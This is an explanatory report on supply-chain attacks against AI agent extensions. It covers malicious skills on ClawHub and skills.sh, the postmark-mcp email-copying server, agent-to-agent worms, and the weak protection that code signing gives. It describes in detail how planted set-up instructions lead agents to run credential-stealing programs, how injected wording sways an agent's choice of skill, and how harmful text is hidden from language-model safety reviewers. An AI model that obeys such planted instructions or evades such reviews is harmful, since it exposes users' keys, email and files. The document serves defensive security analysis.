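Moltbook as a whole offers little help in telling whether a human or an agent wrote a post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, judged accounts by how regularly they posted, since unsupervised agents tend to check the forum on a schedule. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. This evidence is indirect, because an unreliable computer could also make an agent post irregularly. Li also notes that any human with an agent's API key, the secret code it used to log in, could post in its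 name. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found people bypassing the agent check to run spam and prompt injection campaigns.

Even the post's wording is uncertain. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reported that the security company Wiz found that anyone who spotted a key in the website's code could impersonate agents and rewrite posts without logging in. The post was therefore itself unsigned text by an unverified author. Readers can still judge its argument by checking its reasoning.

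### Do the premises hold up?

"Unsigned script" describes a SKILL.md file more accurately than "unsigned binary". A binary is normally a compiled program, which people can't read without special tools, while a SKILL.md file, like a script, is readable text that a machine carries out. In the malicious skills studied in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), 532 of 632 vulnerabilities (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, where anyone who opened the file could have read them. "Binary" is a better description of how agents treat the file, since they usually act on it without anyone having read it first.

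A reviewer can learn a good deal about what a readable skill will do without knowing who wrote it, so a missing signature matters less than it would for a compiled program. Reading doesn't reveal everything, because the effect of an instruction also depends on the model and whatever else is in its context. Text and compiled code can be signed equally well, since signing works on bytes.

The comparison with npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, is less convincing. The AI Times reports contrast ClawdHub with npm because npm has package signatures, but the npm registry makes those signatures itself when it accepts a package. They show that a download matches what the registry accepted, and npm also signs malicious packages. Thor (2026), in *skill.md Is an Unsigned Binary With Your Keys*, agrees with the Moltbook post but points out that the Shai-Hulud worm still compromised hundreds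 of npm packages. The worm stole developers' credentials and used them to add malicious code to their other packages.

Many attacks outside npm have also used validly signed code. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In 2020, SolarWinds customers installed a network-management update that contained a backdoor. The update had a valid company signature because attackers had altered the code before the company signed it.

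Signing would not have stopped the weather skill either, because its author could have generated a key in seconds and signed the skill with it. Nor would it have stopped the larger campaigns that followed. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* found that the attackers behind fake cryptocurrency skills needed no technical exploit, only persuasive documentation and the absence of any review. These attackers were publishing their own new skills, so they didn't need to forge anyone's signature.

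Signatures are best at stopping attacks in which somebody without the publisher's key alters a skill or issues a false update. For example, if agents on Moltbook had signed their posts, an attacker exploiting the hole in its database could still have rewritten a post but couldn't have produced a valid signature for the new text. ClawHub has a skill for this, *Moltbook Signed Posts*. The registry's review note warns that publishing a public key doesn't prove whose key it is, and advises readers to confirm the key through a channel they already trust.

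Moltbook's open database is a serious problem for the proposal to verify authors through the site. It exposed the credentials of around 1.5 million agents, so a Moltbook identity proved very little at the time. The site also confirmed account ownership through Twitter, and that check failed at least once. Astral Codex Ten describes a Moltbook account posing as Grok, xAI's chatbot, that was confirmed through the real Grok's Twitter account. A person later admitted to setting this up with an exploit.

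Similarly, an isnad chain helps only if users have independent reasons to trust some of the people in it. The term comes from the study of hadith, reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds, each traditionally accompanied by a list of the people who passed it on. Scholars used biographical evidence to judge whether each transmitter was reliable, and also examined the content. On a registry with free accounts, one attacker can pose as the author, the auditor and the person who vouches for them both.

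The premise about permissions is stronger than the one about signatures. The weather skill could steal keys because it could read the file that held them, no matter who had signed the skill. BornAgainBeardy agrees and would start with declared permissions that the agent's software enforces, since these need no network of trusted reviewers.

The post assumes the 10% installation rate, so its figure of 126 compromised agents is only an illustration. It may also overstate the number of victims, because Wiz later found about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, and several agents with one owner may hold the same secrets.

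### Five cases

The table shows which questions a signature check answers for five kinds of skill. It assumes that the agent application already has the right public key for each publisher, and that a publisher's signature counts as approval of the bytes. "Open" means that the user still doesn't know the answer after the check.

| Skill | Who released it? | Are these the approved bytes? | How did it get here? | Will it act as described? |
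|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and harmless | Answered | Answered | Partly | Open |
| Signed with a stolen key | Answered wrongly | Answered wrongly | Open | Open |
| Unsigned and harmless | Open | Open | Partly | Open |
| Signed, but fetches its instructions elsewhere | Answered for the folder | Answered for the folder only | Partly, for the folder only | Open |
| Signed by a pseudonymous key with a long clean record | Partly | Answered | Partly | Partly |

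The signed and unsigned harmless skills could have identical instructions and scripts, so they would do the same things. The signature identifies who released one of them but doesn't show how it behaves. A rule of installing only signed skills would reject the other even though it is equally harmless. That may be justified, but today the rule would exclude most of what the registries offer.

A skill signed with a stolen key passes the signature check just as an honest release does. This can leave users worse off than if there were no signature, if they skip a review because they trust the publisher. The stolen key keeps working until the publisher notices the theft and revokes it.

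Attackers could realistically steal a skill publisher's credentials. *Skills registry threat models* describes a common arrangement in which one password-like token controls everything an author has published. The token never expires and is stored unencrypted in the author's home folder. Any program the author runs can read it, including the scripts in somebody else's skill. An attacker could therefore move from one author's skills to another's, much as Shai-Hulud did on npm. Signing would help only if authors kept their signing keys somewhere safer than their publishing tokens.

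When a signed skill fetches its instructions from a web address, the signature covers the address but not the text there. Whoever controls the address can change the agent's instructions without touching the signed folder. The same gap exists for scripts. Remote script execution was the most common attack pattern in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, with 159 instances, or 25.2% of the total. A signature on those skills would have been valid but would not have covered the malicious code.

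With a pseudonymous key, the user can't name the holder but can confirm that the same key signed every earlier release. Two years of harmless releases are some evidence that the next one will be harmless. A Moltbook commenter similarly argued that 847 successful transactions over six months, with no disputes, were better evidence than endorsements from three agents. This is reasonable when endorsements take no effort to give, though transactions can be staged too.

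A long record can also be part of an attack. In 2024, a backdoor turned up in xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. The maintainer responsible used the name Jia Tan and had spent about two years making useful contributions. The holder of a trusted key can also sell it or lose it to a thief, and the key's record will look the same afterwards. Even so, an old pseudonymous key may be better evidence of likely behaviour than a new key belonging to a registered company, though the company is easier to pursue if something goes wrong.

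### What identity adds without any evidence about behaviour

According to Thor, the benefit of signing is that it makes code attributable, not safe. Attribution is useful mainly after an attack. A signature is lasting evidence that the holder of a particular key released a particular file, even if the publisher later deletes the file. If the key belongs to a known company, its customers can demand an explanation or cancel their contracts, and the police know whom to ask. A publisher with a business to protect therefore has a reason to review its skills before signing them.

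An anonymous attacker has much less to lose because, as Thor notes, a malicious author who gets caught can return under a new name for free. Free signing keys wouldn't change that. Accountability deters people only to the extent that a new identity is expensive or slow to obtain.

Identity also lets a registry or employer block everything from one publisher. This could be very efficient, because malicious skills come in batches. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a campaign with 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likewise concludes that the 703 malicious skills it collected from ClawHub reflect a few large campaigns. After confirming that one skill is malicious, a registry can remove the rest from that account, including any that its scanners missed. This won't stop the attacker for long if publishing again requires only another week-old GitHub account.

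Blocking can also hurt honest publishers. Several registries ban a publisher's account and hide all its skills after one malicious release, according to *Skills registry threat models*. A scanner's mistake or a stolen token can therefore remove years of legitimate work along with one bad version. Registries could avoid much of this harm by handling bad versions, bad skills and bad publishers separately.

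An imitator can publish a skill under a misspelt version of another skill's name and give it a valid signature with their own key. To catch this, the user's software has to check that the key belongs to the publisher the user had in mind, or at least display the publisher clearly. A green tick that means only "somebody signed this" would make the imitation more convincing. Keys work better for updates, where the software can require the same key as before, as Android does.

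A publisher's reputation can also be tied to a stable key. Today, stars and reviews belong mostly to names and accounts, and names can change hands. Some registries release a deleted skill's name after a fixed period, ninety days in one example, so a stranger can register it and send a new release to people who still have the old skill installed. If reviews and past findings were tied to the publisher's key instead, a stranger who took over the name would start without a record.

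## How one harmful extension reaches many agents

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something that victims get from a supplier, and so doesn't have to break into each victim's computer. The supplier can be a software company, a lone developer or a registry of other people's work. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who tested ClawHub in January 2026, describes the method in 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* as hijacking trust that victims have already placed in someone else. The SolarWinds attackers exploited customers' trust in a company, but someone who uploads a new skill from an unknown account has no reputation to exploit and depends on whatever trust people have in the registry.

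### Why so many agents share the same exposure

The same SKILL.md file works in dozens of competing products, so an attacker doesn't have to write a version for each. Snyk describes an early campaign of more than 30 skills on ClawHub that targeted both Claude Code users and OpenClaw users. But a malicious program has to match the victim's operating system, and some models follow hostile instructions far more often than others.

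A few registries supply most of these products. In May 2026, *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) listed about 64,000 skills on ClawHub, 91,000 on skills.sh, 36,000 on SkillsDirectory and 288,000 on LobeHub. One upload to a large registry can therefore reach many people. The concentration also helps defenders, because a registry that removes a skill stops all further installations from its pages.

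Removing a skill from one catalogue doesn't remove copies from others. O'Reilly's harmless test skill, "What Would Elon Do?", is still available from catalogues that have nothing to do with his experiment. Open Skill Index's *What Would Elon Do?* page gives one command to install it for Claude and another for OpenClaw. ClawKit's *What Would Elon Do?* page labels its copy "Official Verified", although the text just below says the skill is a security demonstration. Both copies are harmless, but a malicious skill could be copied and labelled in the same way.

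### ClawHavoc, January and February 2026

ClawHub was growing fast when the attackers arrived. Daily skill submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February, according to Snyk's data, and some of the increase probably came from the attackers.

*ClawHavoc*, by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a prediction market. A few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. The security company Koi disclosed the attack on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. By 3 February, the project had removed the skills by hand, according to a notice on GitHub.

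The attackers chose subjects that would attract people with something to steal. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 29 misspellings of ClawHub's name and 17 skills for Google Workspace. Antiy CERT suspects that a language model wrote the documentation, which looked professional and often ran to 500–700 lines. The attackers claimed in a section on prerequisites that the skill needed a helper program, which was actually malware. Mac users got Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to collect passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Windows users got a trojan that could also record keystrokes.

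In this technique, known as ClickFix, attackers persuade people to run the harmful command themselves. Antiy CERT notes that experienced developers can be especially vulnerable, because they are used to installing extra components for AI tools. An agent could make the same mistake if it treated the prerequisite as part of its task. Because the malware was on outside servers, the attackers could use the same few servers for hundreds of skills.

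Reports of ClawHavoc give different totals, mainly because investigators counted different things on different dates. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, published its count on 9 February, according to BitDegree's *ClawHub Flooded with Malicious Plugins, SlowMist Issues Warning*.

| Investigator | Date (2026) | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | Malicious skills among all 2,857 then on ClawHub |
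| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | Malicious packages in ClawHub's history |
| SlowMist | 9 February | 472 | Entries that its monitoring system flagged as high-risk |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Koi's findings to date, with the registry at over 10,700 skills |

Antiy CERT's total is the largest because it includes packages that ClawHub had already taken down. Its timeline shows roughly 390 malicious skills by the end of 31 January, close to Koi's 341. Antiy CERT doesn't break down its total. The other 800 or so may have appeared over the next five days, or some may be extra packages of the same skill.

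The two companies also define the campaign differently. Koi assigned 335 of its 341 skills to ClawHavoc and excluded the other six because they used different techniques. Antiy CERT counts at least some of those six in its 1,184, so its total covers malicious packages in general, not only ClawHavoc. SlowMist found the same few domains and IP addresses in hundreds of skills, as Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub’s AI Plugin Ecosystem* reports. Searching for shared addresses is quick, but it misses any skill that uses a new server.

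Koi's first audit found that 11.9% of the skills in the registry were malicious, which is the best estimate of how common they were at one moment. Its later total is at most about 7.7% of the registry, so the malicious share fell even as the number of malicious skills rose. Most of the 1,184 malicious skills Antiy CERT counted were no longer among the 3,498 left on ClawHub after the clean-up, so dividing the first number by the second would not give the malicious share.

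Antiy CERT traced the malicious packages to only 12 author accounts. Two of them, Hightower6eu with 677 packages and the next largest with 390, published 90% of the total. This doesn't show how many people were involved, because one person can run several accounts.

Nobody has reliably measured the damage. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports 247,000 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but neither figure appears in Koi's or Antiy CERT's investigations. Tencent also dates all 1,184 skills to late January, which conflicts with Antiy CERT's timeline. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still available on 5 February, downloaded a total of 14,285 times. That total doesn't show how many infections occurred, because someone still had to run the helper program after downloading a package, and O'Reilly had recently shown that anyone could inflate ClawHub's download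 counts.

Attackers kept using the method after it was publicized. Unit 42 found one of the original malware servers still in use more than three months later. On 17 May it also saw two new skills for traders that used the same fake prerequisite but a different server and different malware. One of the skills had passed ClawHub's automated audit. PolySwarm reports that attackers had meanwhile started posting harmful instructions in comments on ClawHub, so they could reach users without publishing a skill.

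### What the account-age rule could and couldn't stop

According to Antiy CERT, ClawHub's only restriction on publishers was that their GitHub account had to be at least a week old. An attacker who lost an account therefore had to wait a week before publishing from a new one, unless they already had another that was old enough.

The rule did not limit how much one account could publish, which was the greater weakness in this case. If ClawHub had allowed each account ten new skills a day, the seven accounts active on 31 January could have released at most 70 malicious skills that day instead of 386. Few honest publishers would notice such a limit, though a company releasing a large collection at once would need an exemption.

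A week is also a short wait for someone who expects to steal cryptocurrency, and attackers who don't want to wait can take over an older account. PolySwarm thinks some of the 12 accounts may originally have belonged to other people, and Tencent describes all 12 as compromised. If either is right, a longer minimum age wouldn't have kept those accounts out. The rule didn't stop this campaign, but there is no record of how many other attackers it deterred, so it may still have been useful.

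After Koi's report, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report skills. ClawHub now hides a skill automatically once three users have reported it, and each user can have up to 20 reports open. This can hide a bad skill quickly, but an attacker with a few accounts could also use it to hide an honest competitor's skill.

### How a new skill can look popular

An unknown publisher still has to get people to notice a skill. In late January 2026, before Koi's disclosure, O'Reilly tested how hard that was. He advertised a skill as a way to think like Elon Musk and put a simulated backdoor in it. The backdoor made the agent run a command that contacted his server, which only logged the request. Users then saw a message that they had been harmlessly hacked. He found that ClawHub counted every download request, even if the same person sent thousands of them. He told The Stack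 that he raised his count to over 4,000, which put the skill at the top of the download chart.

By O'Reilly's count, 16 developers in seven countries then downloaded the skill in about eight hours, and he ended the experiment. The number is small, and there was no comparison skill with a genuine download count, so the experiment can't show how many developers came because of the skill's ranking. But it shows that a stranger could take first place on the site within hours. O'Reilly told 404 Media that Steinberger responded quickly and began fixing the flaws.

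An attacker can also write text tailored to the registry's search engine, without manipulating the counter. Saha and colleagues tested this with 100 popular ClawHub skills, 20 each from the email, travel, tax, health and prompt categories. They changed only the wording of SKILL.md and tested how this affected search, the agent's choice between skills, and the registry's safety check.

Many registries search with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The registry ranks skills by how similar their embeddings are to the embedding of the user's query. Saha and colleagues used an automated search to find short additions to a skill's file, about 1% of its length, that increased this similarity. With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86.14% of pairs.

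Altered skills reached the top ten in 80% of cases, but each competed against only the 20 leading skills in its category, so an average skill would reach the top ten about half the time. The gain was larger for the top three, which altered skills reached in 56% of cases, compared with about 15% expected by chance. Text tuned for a different embedding model, without access to its internals, put 14–18% of the altered skills in the top three and about half in the top ten, roughly what chance would give. So an attacker needs feedback from the registry's own search engine, or from the same embedding model, to gain much.

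The researchers also tried a ranking formula modelled on ClawHub's, which takes popularity into account:

score = word match + embedding similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

If the logarithm is natural, a skill with 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000, gains 0.51 points. O'Reilly's 4,000 fake downloads would have added 0.66. These are large bonuses, since embedding similarity normally can't exceed 1, and the first few hundred downloads add most of the bonus. With an average download count, the altered skills beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. With no downloads, they won 94% of comparisons with newly published skills at launch but only 40% an hour later, after the researchers had updated the rivals' download counts. A dishonest publisher who could fake downloads and tune the text would have a considerable advantage.

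In the second experiment, an agent chose between an original skill and a copy that differed only in one added sentence in its description. The sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, told the agent to prefer it, or claimed that it was trustworthy or actively maintained. The agent ran on four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B), with 2,000 trials for each. The 77.6% average preference for adversarial variants comes from these trials, where an agent with no preference would have scored 50%. No variant added a neutral sentence, so some of the preference may be for longer descriptions. A real registry would also offer more than two choices, and few would be nearly identical.

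The third experiment used a local copy of a ClawHub-style safety check, which combined fixed rules, a language-model review and a VirusTotal scan. The researchers added harmful instructions to 47 skills that had passed every stage, producing 94 malicious versions. The check labelled 68.2% of these malicious and the rest suspicious. Under a policy that blocks only skills labelled malicious, about 32% would have stayed available with a warning, even though the researchers had not tried to hide the instructions.

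The paper's headline result, that 36.5–100% of malicious skills avoid a blocking verdict, should be compared with that 32%. Trying to persuade the reviewing model to give a favourable verdict raised the rate only to 36.5%. Rewriting the harmful instruction in innocent-sounding language raised it to 73.9%. All the skills got through when the harmful text was outside the part of the file that the model read. A registry can fix this by having the model read the whole file, but innocent-sounding language is much harder to deal with.

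Saha and colleagues tested the stages separately and never uploaded a malicious skill. Multiplying their percentages would not reliably estimate how often a skill would pass every stage, because text written to rank well in a search engine may be easier or harder for a safety check to detect. The sample is also small, and other registries may rank and review skills differently. The experiments show that wording alone can influence each stage, but they don't measure how many real users an attacker would reach.

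### The skills.sh campaign of July 2026

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack that drew many installs. On 2 July 2026, the GitHub user karli-paperclip copied the public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an organisation with a nearly identical name. The repository included several useful skills. By 5 July, the copied skills were listed on skills.sh, where one already showed 2,264 installs. The skill files were still exact copies of the genuine ones.

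On 11 July, the attacker added a harmful set-up guide to the skills. An agent that followed it would download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords, access keys and other credentials. That day the skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list. They stayed popular for the rest of the month, and by 2 August the site showed more than 1.7 million installs for them combined.

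The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful instructions were in the separate guide, which an agent would open only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. Other skills in the family directed the agent to the skill that used the guide, so they could lead an agent to the harmful command even if their own main files did not contain it.

The number of victims is unknown. The 1.7 million figure from Skills.sh is a count of installations, so a person who installs six skills adds six to the total. Zenity Labs found several skills with counts of nearly 300,000 each, as one would expect if most people installed the whole family together. In that case the total would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the set, including repeat installations by the same person or by automated build systems. Some installations were made before 11 July, when the skill files were still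 clean. The attacker may also have inflated the count, as O'Reilly did on ClawHub, although Zenity Labs doesn't report any sign of this. But the counter also leaves out users who don't share their data.

Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. By then the harmful guide had been online for about three weeks. Zenity Labs warns that copies may remain in other repositories, in catalogues that gather skills from elsewhere and on users' computers. Deleting a copy doesn't protect keys that were already stolen, so anyone whose agent ran the program needs to replace every key the program could read.

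### A malicious tool server

The best-known malicious tool server is postmark-mcp, an npm package for sending email through the Postmark service. Koi, which discovered the attack in September 2025, called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The publisher copied code from Postmark's legitimate project and released it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address at a domain linked to the publisher.

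In this attack, the agent asked the server to send an email, and the server sent it and confirmed success. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because there was no hostile text for it to read.

Koi describes the case as a betrayal of trust built over months, and notes that the publisher appeared to be a real engineer with a history of legitimate projects. But according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the package first appeared on 15 September 2025 and the malicious version followed on 17 September. If those dates are right, the package had a clean record of only two days, and its 15 earlier versions show that version numbers can make a package look much older than it is.

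The scale is also uncertain. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, but npm's counts include downloads by mirrors and automated build systems. Koi guessed that a fifth were in active use, in about 300 organisations, and that the server was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. No one has confirmed these guesses. When Koi contacted the publisher, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but copies already installed kept forwarding email until users removed them.

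### Whether agents can infect one another

In the attacks so far, each victim or agent obtained the extension from a catalogue. A worm would spread without one, because each compromised agent would pass the harmful instructions on to others. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this with AI email assistants in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. An assistant stored an incoming message that contained a self-copying instruction. When the assistant later retrieved the message to help write a reply, it copied the instruction into the reply, which the recipient's assistant could then store. The experiment took place in a laboratory and didn't involve skills.

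VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a later, similar attempt using a publicly available ClawHub skill called wake-up, which offered agents membership of a "collective consciousness". Its author instructed agents to recruit others and to contact the author's server every four hours for further instructions. The server also tracked who had referred whom and counted "infections". VirusTotal thinks the skill was probably an art project or a social experiment. It does not report how many agents joined or whether any of them recruited another.

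Attempts to spread through a deployed skill have been documented, but actual spread from agent to agent has not. A worm keeps growing only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. If one in ten agents that received the worm's instructions obeyed them, each compromised agent would have to contact more than ten new agents on average. Most agents have had few chances to communicate with strangers' agents, though a forum such as Moltbook lets many agents read what one agent posts. For skills, nobody has measured how many new agents each compromised agent contacts or what share of them obey.

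Agents can also act together without infecting each other. Unit 42 describes a skill called letssendit that had agents pool cryptocurrency in a wallet its operator controlled. The operator planned to buy a new token cheaply before the agents did, then sell it once their activity had attracted outside buyers. Each agent needed only the skill and the address of a common server. This is a simpler way to control many agents than a worm, because the registry distributes the skill.

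### What carries over from npm and PyPI

Attackers also use most of these methods on npm and on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. They register misspelt names, copy legitimate projects, inflate download counts and add malicious code to packages that people already use. The defences that work there, such as limits on new publishers and rapid removal, should largely work for agent extensions too. As with packages, though, a registry can delete its own copy of an extension but not the copies people have installed.

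The skills.sh attacker also published two credential-stealing packages on PyPI, where defenders reacted much faster. Researchers identified the first, published on 13 July, in under two hours, and the second, published on 20 July, within an hour. The attacker's skills kept trending until 1 August, three weeks after they became harmful.

Because PyPI has been attacked for years, researchers and companies scan its new packages and report malicious ones to OSV, a shared public database. OSV listed each of the attacker's two packages on the day it was published. Much of the equivalent information about skills is in separate lists kept by individual security companies. The comparison is imperfect because the PyPI packages contained the stealing program itself, which is easier to recognise than a set-up guide with instructions for an agent to download one. Despite the quick detection, both packages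 recorded downloads until 26 July, although some of those may have been by researchers and automated systems.

An npm package can run a script during installation with all the user's permissions, and the Shai-Hulud worm used that ability to steal credentials. Unit 42 therefore overstates the contrast with npm and PyPI when it says the deeper difference is that programming languages and containers restrict conventional malware, while a malicious skill gets the agent's full authority. The larger difference is that an agent is often already logged in to the user's email, files and other services, and can use all of them by following a written instruction, so the attacker doesn't have to write code for each service.

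A developer traditionally picks an npm package by name, perhaps after reading about it, whereas an agent may choose a skill itself by comparing the descriptions of several. This makes the sort of persuasive wording that Saha and colleagues tested more useful to an attacker. Coding agents now choose npm packages as well, so this difference is likely to shrink.

Skills are less exposed than npm packages in one respect, because the Agent Skills format has no field for dependencies. An npm package can list other packages it needs, and the installer fetches them automatically, along with the packages those need in turn. A single compromised package can therefore reach thousands of programs whose developers have never heard of it. A compromised skill mostly reaches the people who install it or a collection that contains it. But a skill can include an instruction to install or consult another skill,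 as the fake Paperclip skills did. This kind of dependency appears in no list that a security tool could check, so someone has to read the skill's text to find it.

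## How an extension can change after it has been approved

### The gap between review and use

The fake Paperclip skills and postmark-mcp were both harmless when people began installing them. Anyone who inspected them in their first days would have correctly found nothing wrong, but agents later ran something different. The review-to-use gap is the time between someone inspecting an extension and an agent acting on it. If the extension, or anything it relies on, changes during that time, the review is weak evidence of what the agent will do.

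The gap can last for months, because users typically approve a skill only once. Li and colleagues contrast this single, persistent approval with MCP clients, which may ask the user to confirm each action. New material also often arrives when nobody is watching. Monperrus (2026) points out in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* that coding agents can install dependencies, run tests and apply patches without a person stepping in each time.

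### Four routes to a changed extension

A publisher can edit an extension after it has been approved. Installed copies don't change until someone updates or reinstalls them, but many installers then fetch whatever is in the publisher's repository at that moment. Red Hat (2026) describes this weakness in plug-ins for Claude Code, which can bundle skills, commands, scripts and tool servers. Their updates have no pinned version or content hash, so one malicious commit (a recorded change to the repository) reaches everyone who installs afterwards. Users also approve only the installation, not each script or server the plug-in later uses.

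Someone other than the original publisher can edit an extension after it has been approved. AIR, a company that sells security for agent extensions, reports in *Plugin4Shell* that it hijacked 925 skills already in use by taking over the repositories behind them, and that this affected 134,000 agents.

A tool server can change its tool descriptions without anyone installing anything. The client requests the tool list when it connects, so the server can send a harmless description on the day the user approves it and a different one a week later. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer warned of this in their 2025 notice and called it a "rug pull". The protocol lets a server announce that its list has changed, but a malicious server can skip the announcement and send the new list at the next connection. The server's code can also change while its descriptions stay the same. For example, the line of code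 that made postmark-mcp copy people's emails required no new description.

A script in a skill may need a separate software package, called a dependency, to run. If the skill names the package but not the version, the dependency is unpinned. Whoever controls the package can then replace the code that the script uses without changing the skill.

Finally, a skill can tell the agent to fetch instructions from a web address, and the page there can change. The skill for joining Moltbook did this openly, telling agents to return to the site every four hours or more, fetch a page and follow it. Willison (2026) remarked in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that users had to hope the site's owner would never turn on them and nobody would break into the site. Reviewing the skill once couldn't rule out either event, because the skill was designed to give agents new instructions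 later.

A page can also become harmful without the skill's author intending it. Authors often make up an address as an example, but a stranger may control that domain. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found such domains sending visitors to scams in September 2026. The domains also appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub. The redirects were cloaked so that only some visitors saw them. The researchers observed them on Macs, and a reviewer who opened the same address on another system might have seen nothing suspicious.

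### The AIR experiment of June 2026

AIR tested the web-page route on real users and published the results on 22 June 2026. It wrote a skill that offered to build a landing page for a brand with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR then proposed adding the skill to a GitHub repository that had 156 skills and around 36,000 stars. The maintainers merged it after a few days. Stars belong to a whole repository, so the new skill looked as popular as the collection. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

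The skill's files contained no harmful code. They sent the agent to an outside address for set-up instructions, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by skills.sh, rated the skill safe because they examined only its own files. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

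Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found that the skill's set-up instructions were what a careful author would write for a new and changing tool, except that the address belonged to AIR instead of Google. A reviewer who checked who owned the domain could therefore have rejected the skill, but only because AIR was imitating another company. A publisher with a real product could link to its own website and change the page later, and the skill would still pass the ownership check.

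Others can verify part of this account. Hoppe traced the proposal, the review and the file on GitHub, and the file was still there on 23 September. The Hacker News considers the method sound, because the scanners look only at the submitted package and other researchers have demonstrated the same weakness.

AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed either claim and that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) draws on The Hacker News, so it isn't a separate check. AIR counted agents from the addresses the script sent back, which could count the same person twice and would miss agents that read the page but didn't run the script. Even a tenth of the reported number would be a lot for a skill that AIR says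 took less than an hour to prepare.

AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents, which goes further than the evidence. If the count is right, AIR got its code to run on thousands of machines, and a criminal could have used that access to steal files. But AIR's script collected only an email address. What else it could have done depended on each agent's permissions, and AIR has not shown that it could have taken full control of every agent.

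### A dependency that becomes harmful later

SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* uses a code-formatting skill to demonstrate how a skill's dependencies can change after approval. Python scripts can list the packages they need in a comment at the top of the file. When an agent runs such a script with the tool uv, uv downloads the listed packages from PyPI into a temporary environment and starts the script. SafeDep's script named one package without specifying a version, so uv downloaded the latest. The package was harmless, but its owner could have published a harmful version at any time.

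An attack of this kind might go as follows:

1. On Monday, the attacker publishes the skill and version 1.0 of the package. Both are harmless.
2. On Tuesday, a reviewer reads the whole skill and the source code of version 1.0, runs the script in a test environment, and approves the skill.
3. On Friday, the attacker publishes version 1.1, which steals passwords.
4. On Saturday, an agent uses the skill. The script hasn't changed, but uv downloads version 1.1 and runs it with the agent's permissions.

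No inspection on Tuesday could have found the malicious code, even with a better scanner or a longer test, because the attacker didn't publish it until Friday and may not have written it yet. According to SafeDep, the code that runs is determined at run time, not during review.

The reviewer could still have noticed that the dependency had no version number. The Python standard for such lists recommends pinning versions but does not require it, so a missing version is weak evidence of bad intent. A rule against unpinned dependencies would have stopped this skill, and probably many others whose honest authors hadn't thought about versions. That seems acceptable, since an honest author can add a version number in a minute. SafeDep stresses that the same risk exists in any open-source software, and that neither uv nor the standard is at fault.

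### Approval tied to a content hash

One way to close part of the gap is to approve particular bytes instead of a name. The basic procedure, on which schemes such as SIGIL build, works like this:

1. The reviewer obtains the complete folder, including scripts and reference files.
2. A program computes the SHA-256 hash of each file and lists the hashes beside the file names in a fixed order.
3. The program hashes that list. The result is a single value for the whole folder, which changes if anyone edits, adds, removes or renames a file.
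4. The reviewer approves the skill, and the program stores the value where the skill itself can't alter it.
5. Before the agent loads the skill, its software computes the value again from the files on disk.
6. If the two values match, the agent loads the skill. Otherwise the software refuses and asks for a new review.

The list has to cover the whole folder, because a hash of SKILL.md alone would stay the same if someone replaced a script. The software must also compare the files with the list immediately before loading them, and then load the same bytes it checked. If it checks the files when the agent starts but reads them an hour later, somebody could change them in between.

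For a tool server, the client can hash each tool's name, description and parameters in the same way and stop if any of them changes, but this doesn't detect changes to the server's code.

Suppose a company approves a skill for filling in travel claims. The skill's folder contains SKILL.md and a Python script with one unpinned dependency. SKILL.md tells the agent to read the latest instructions on the publisher's website before filling in a claim. At approval, the folder's hash begins with 7c1e. The table shows what happens if one thing changes afterwards (the hashes are invented).

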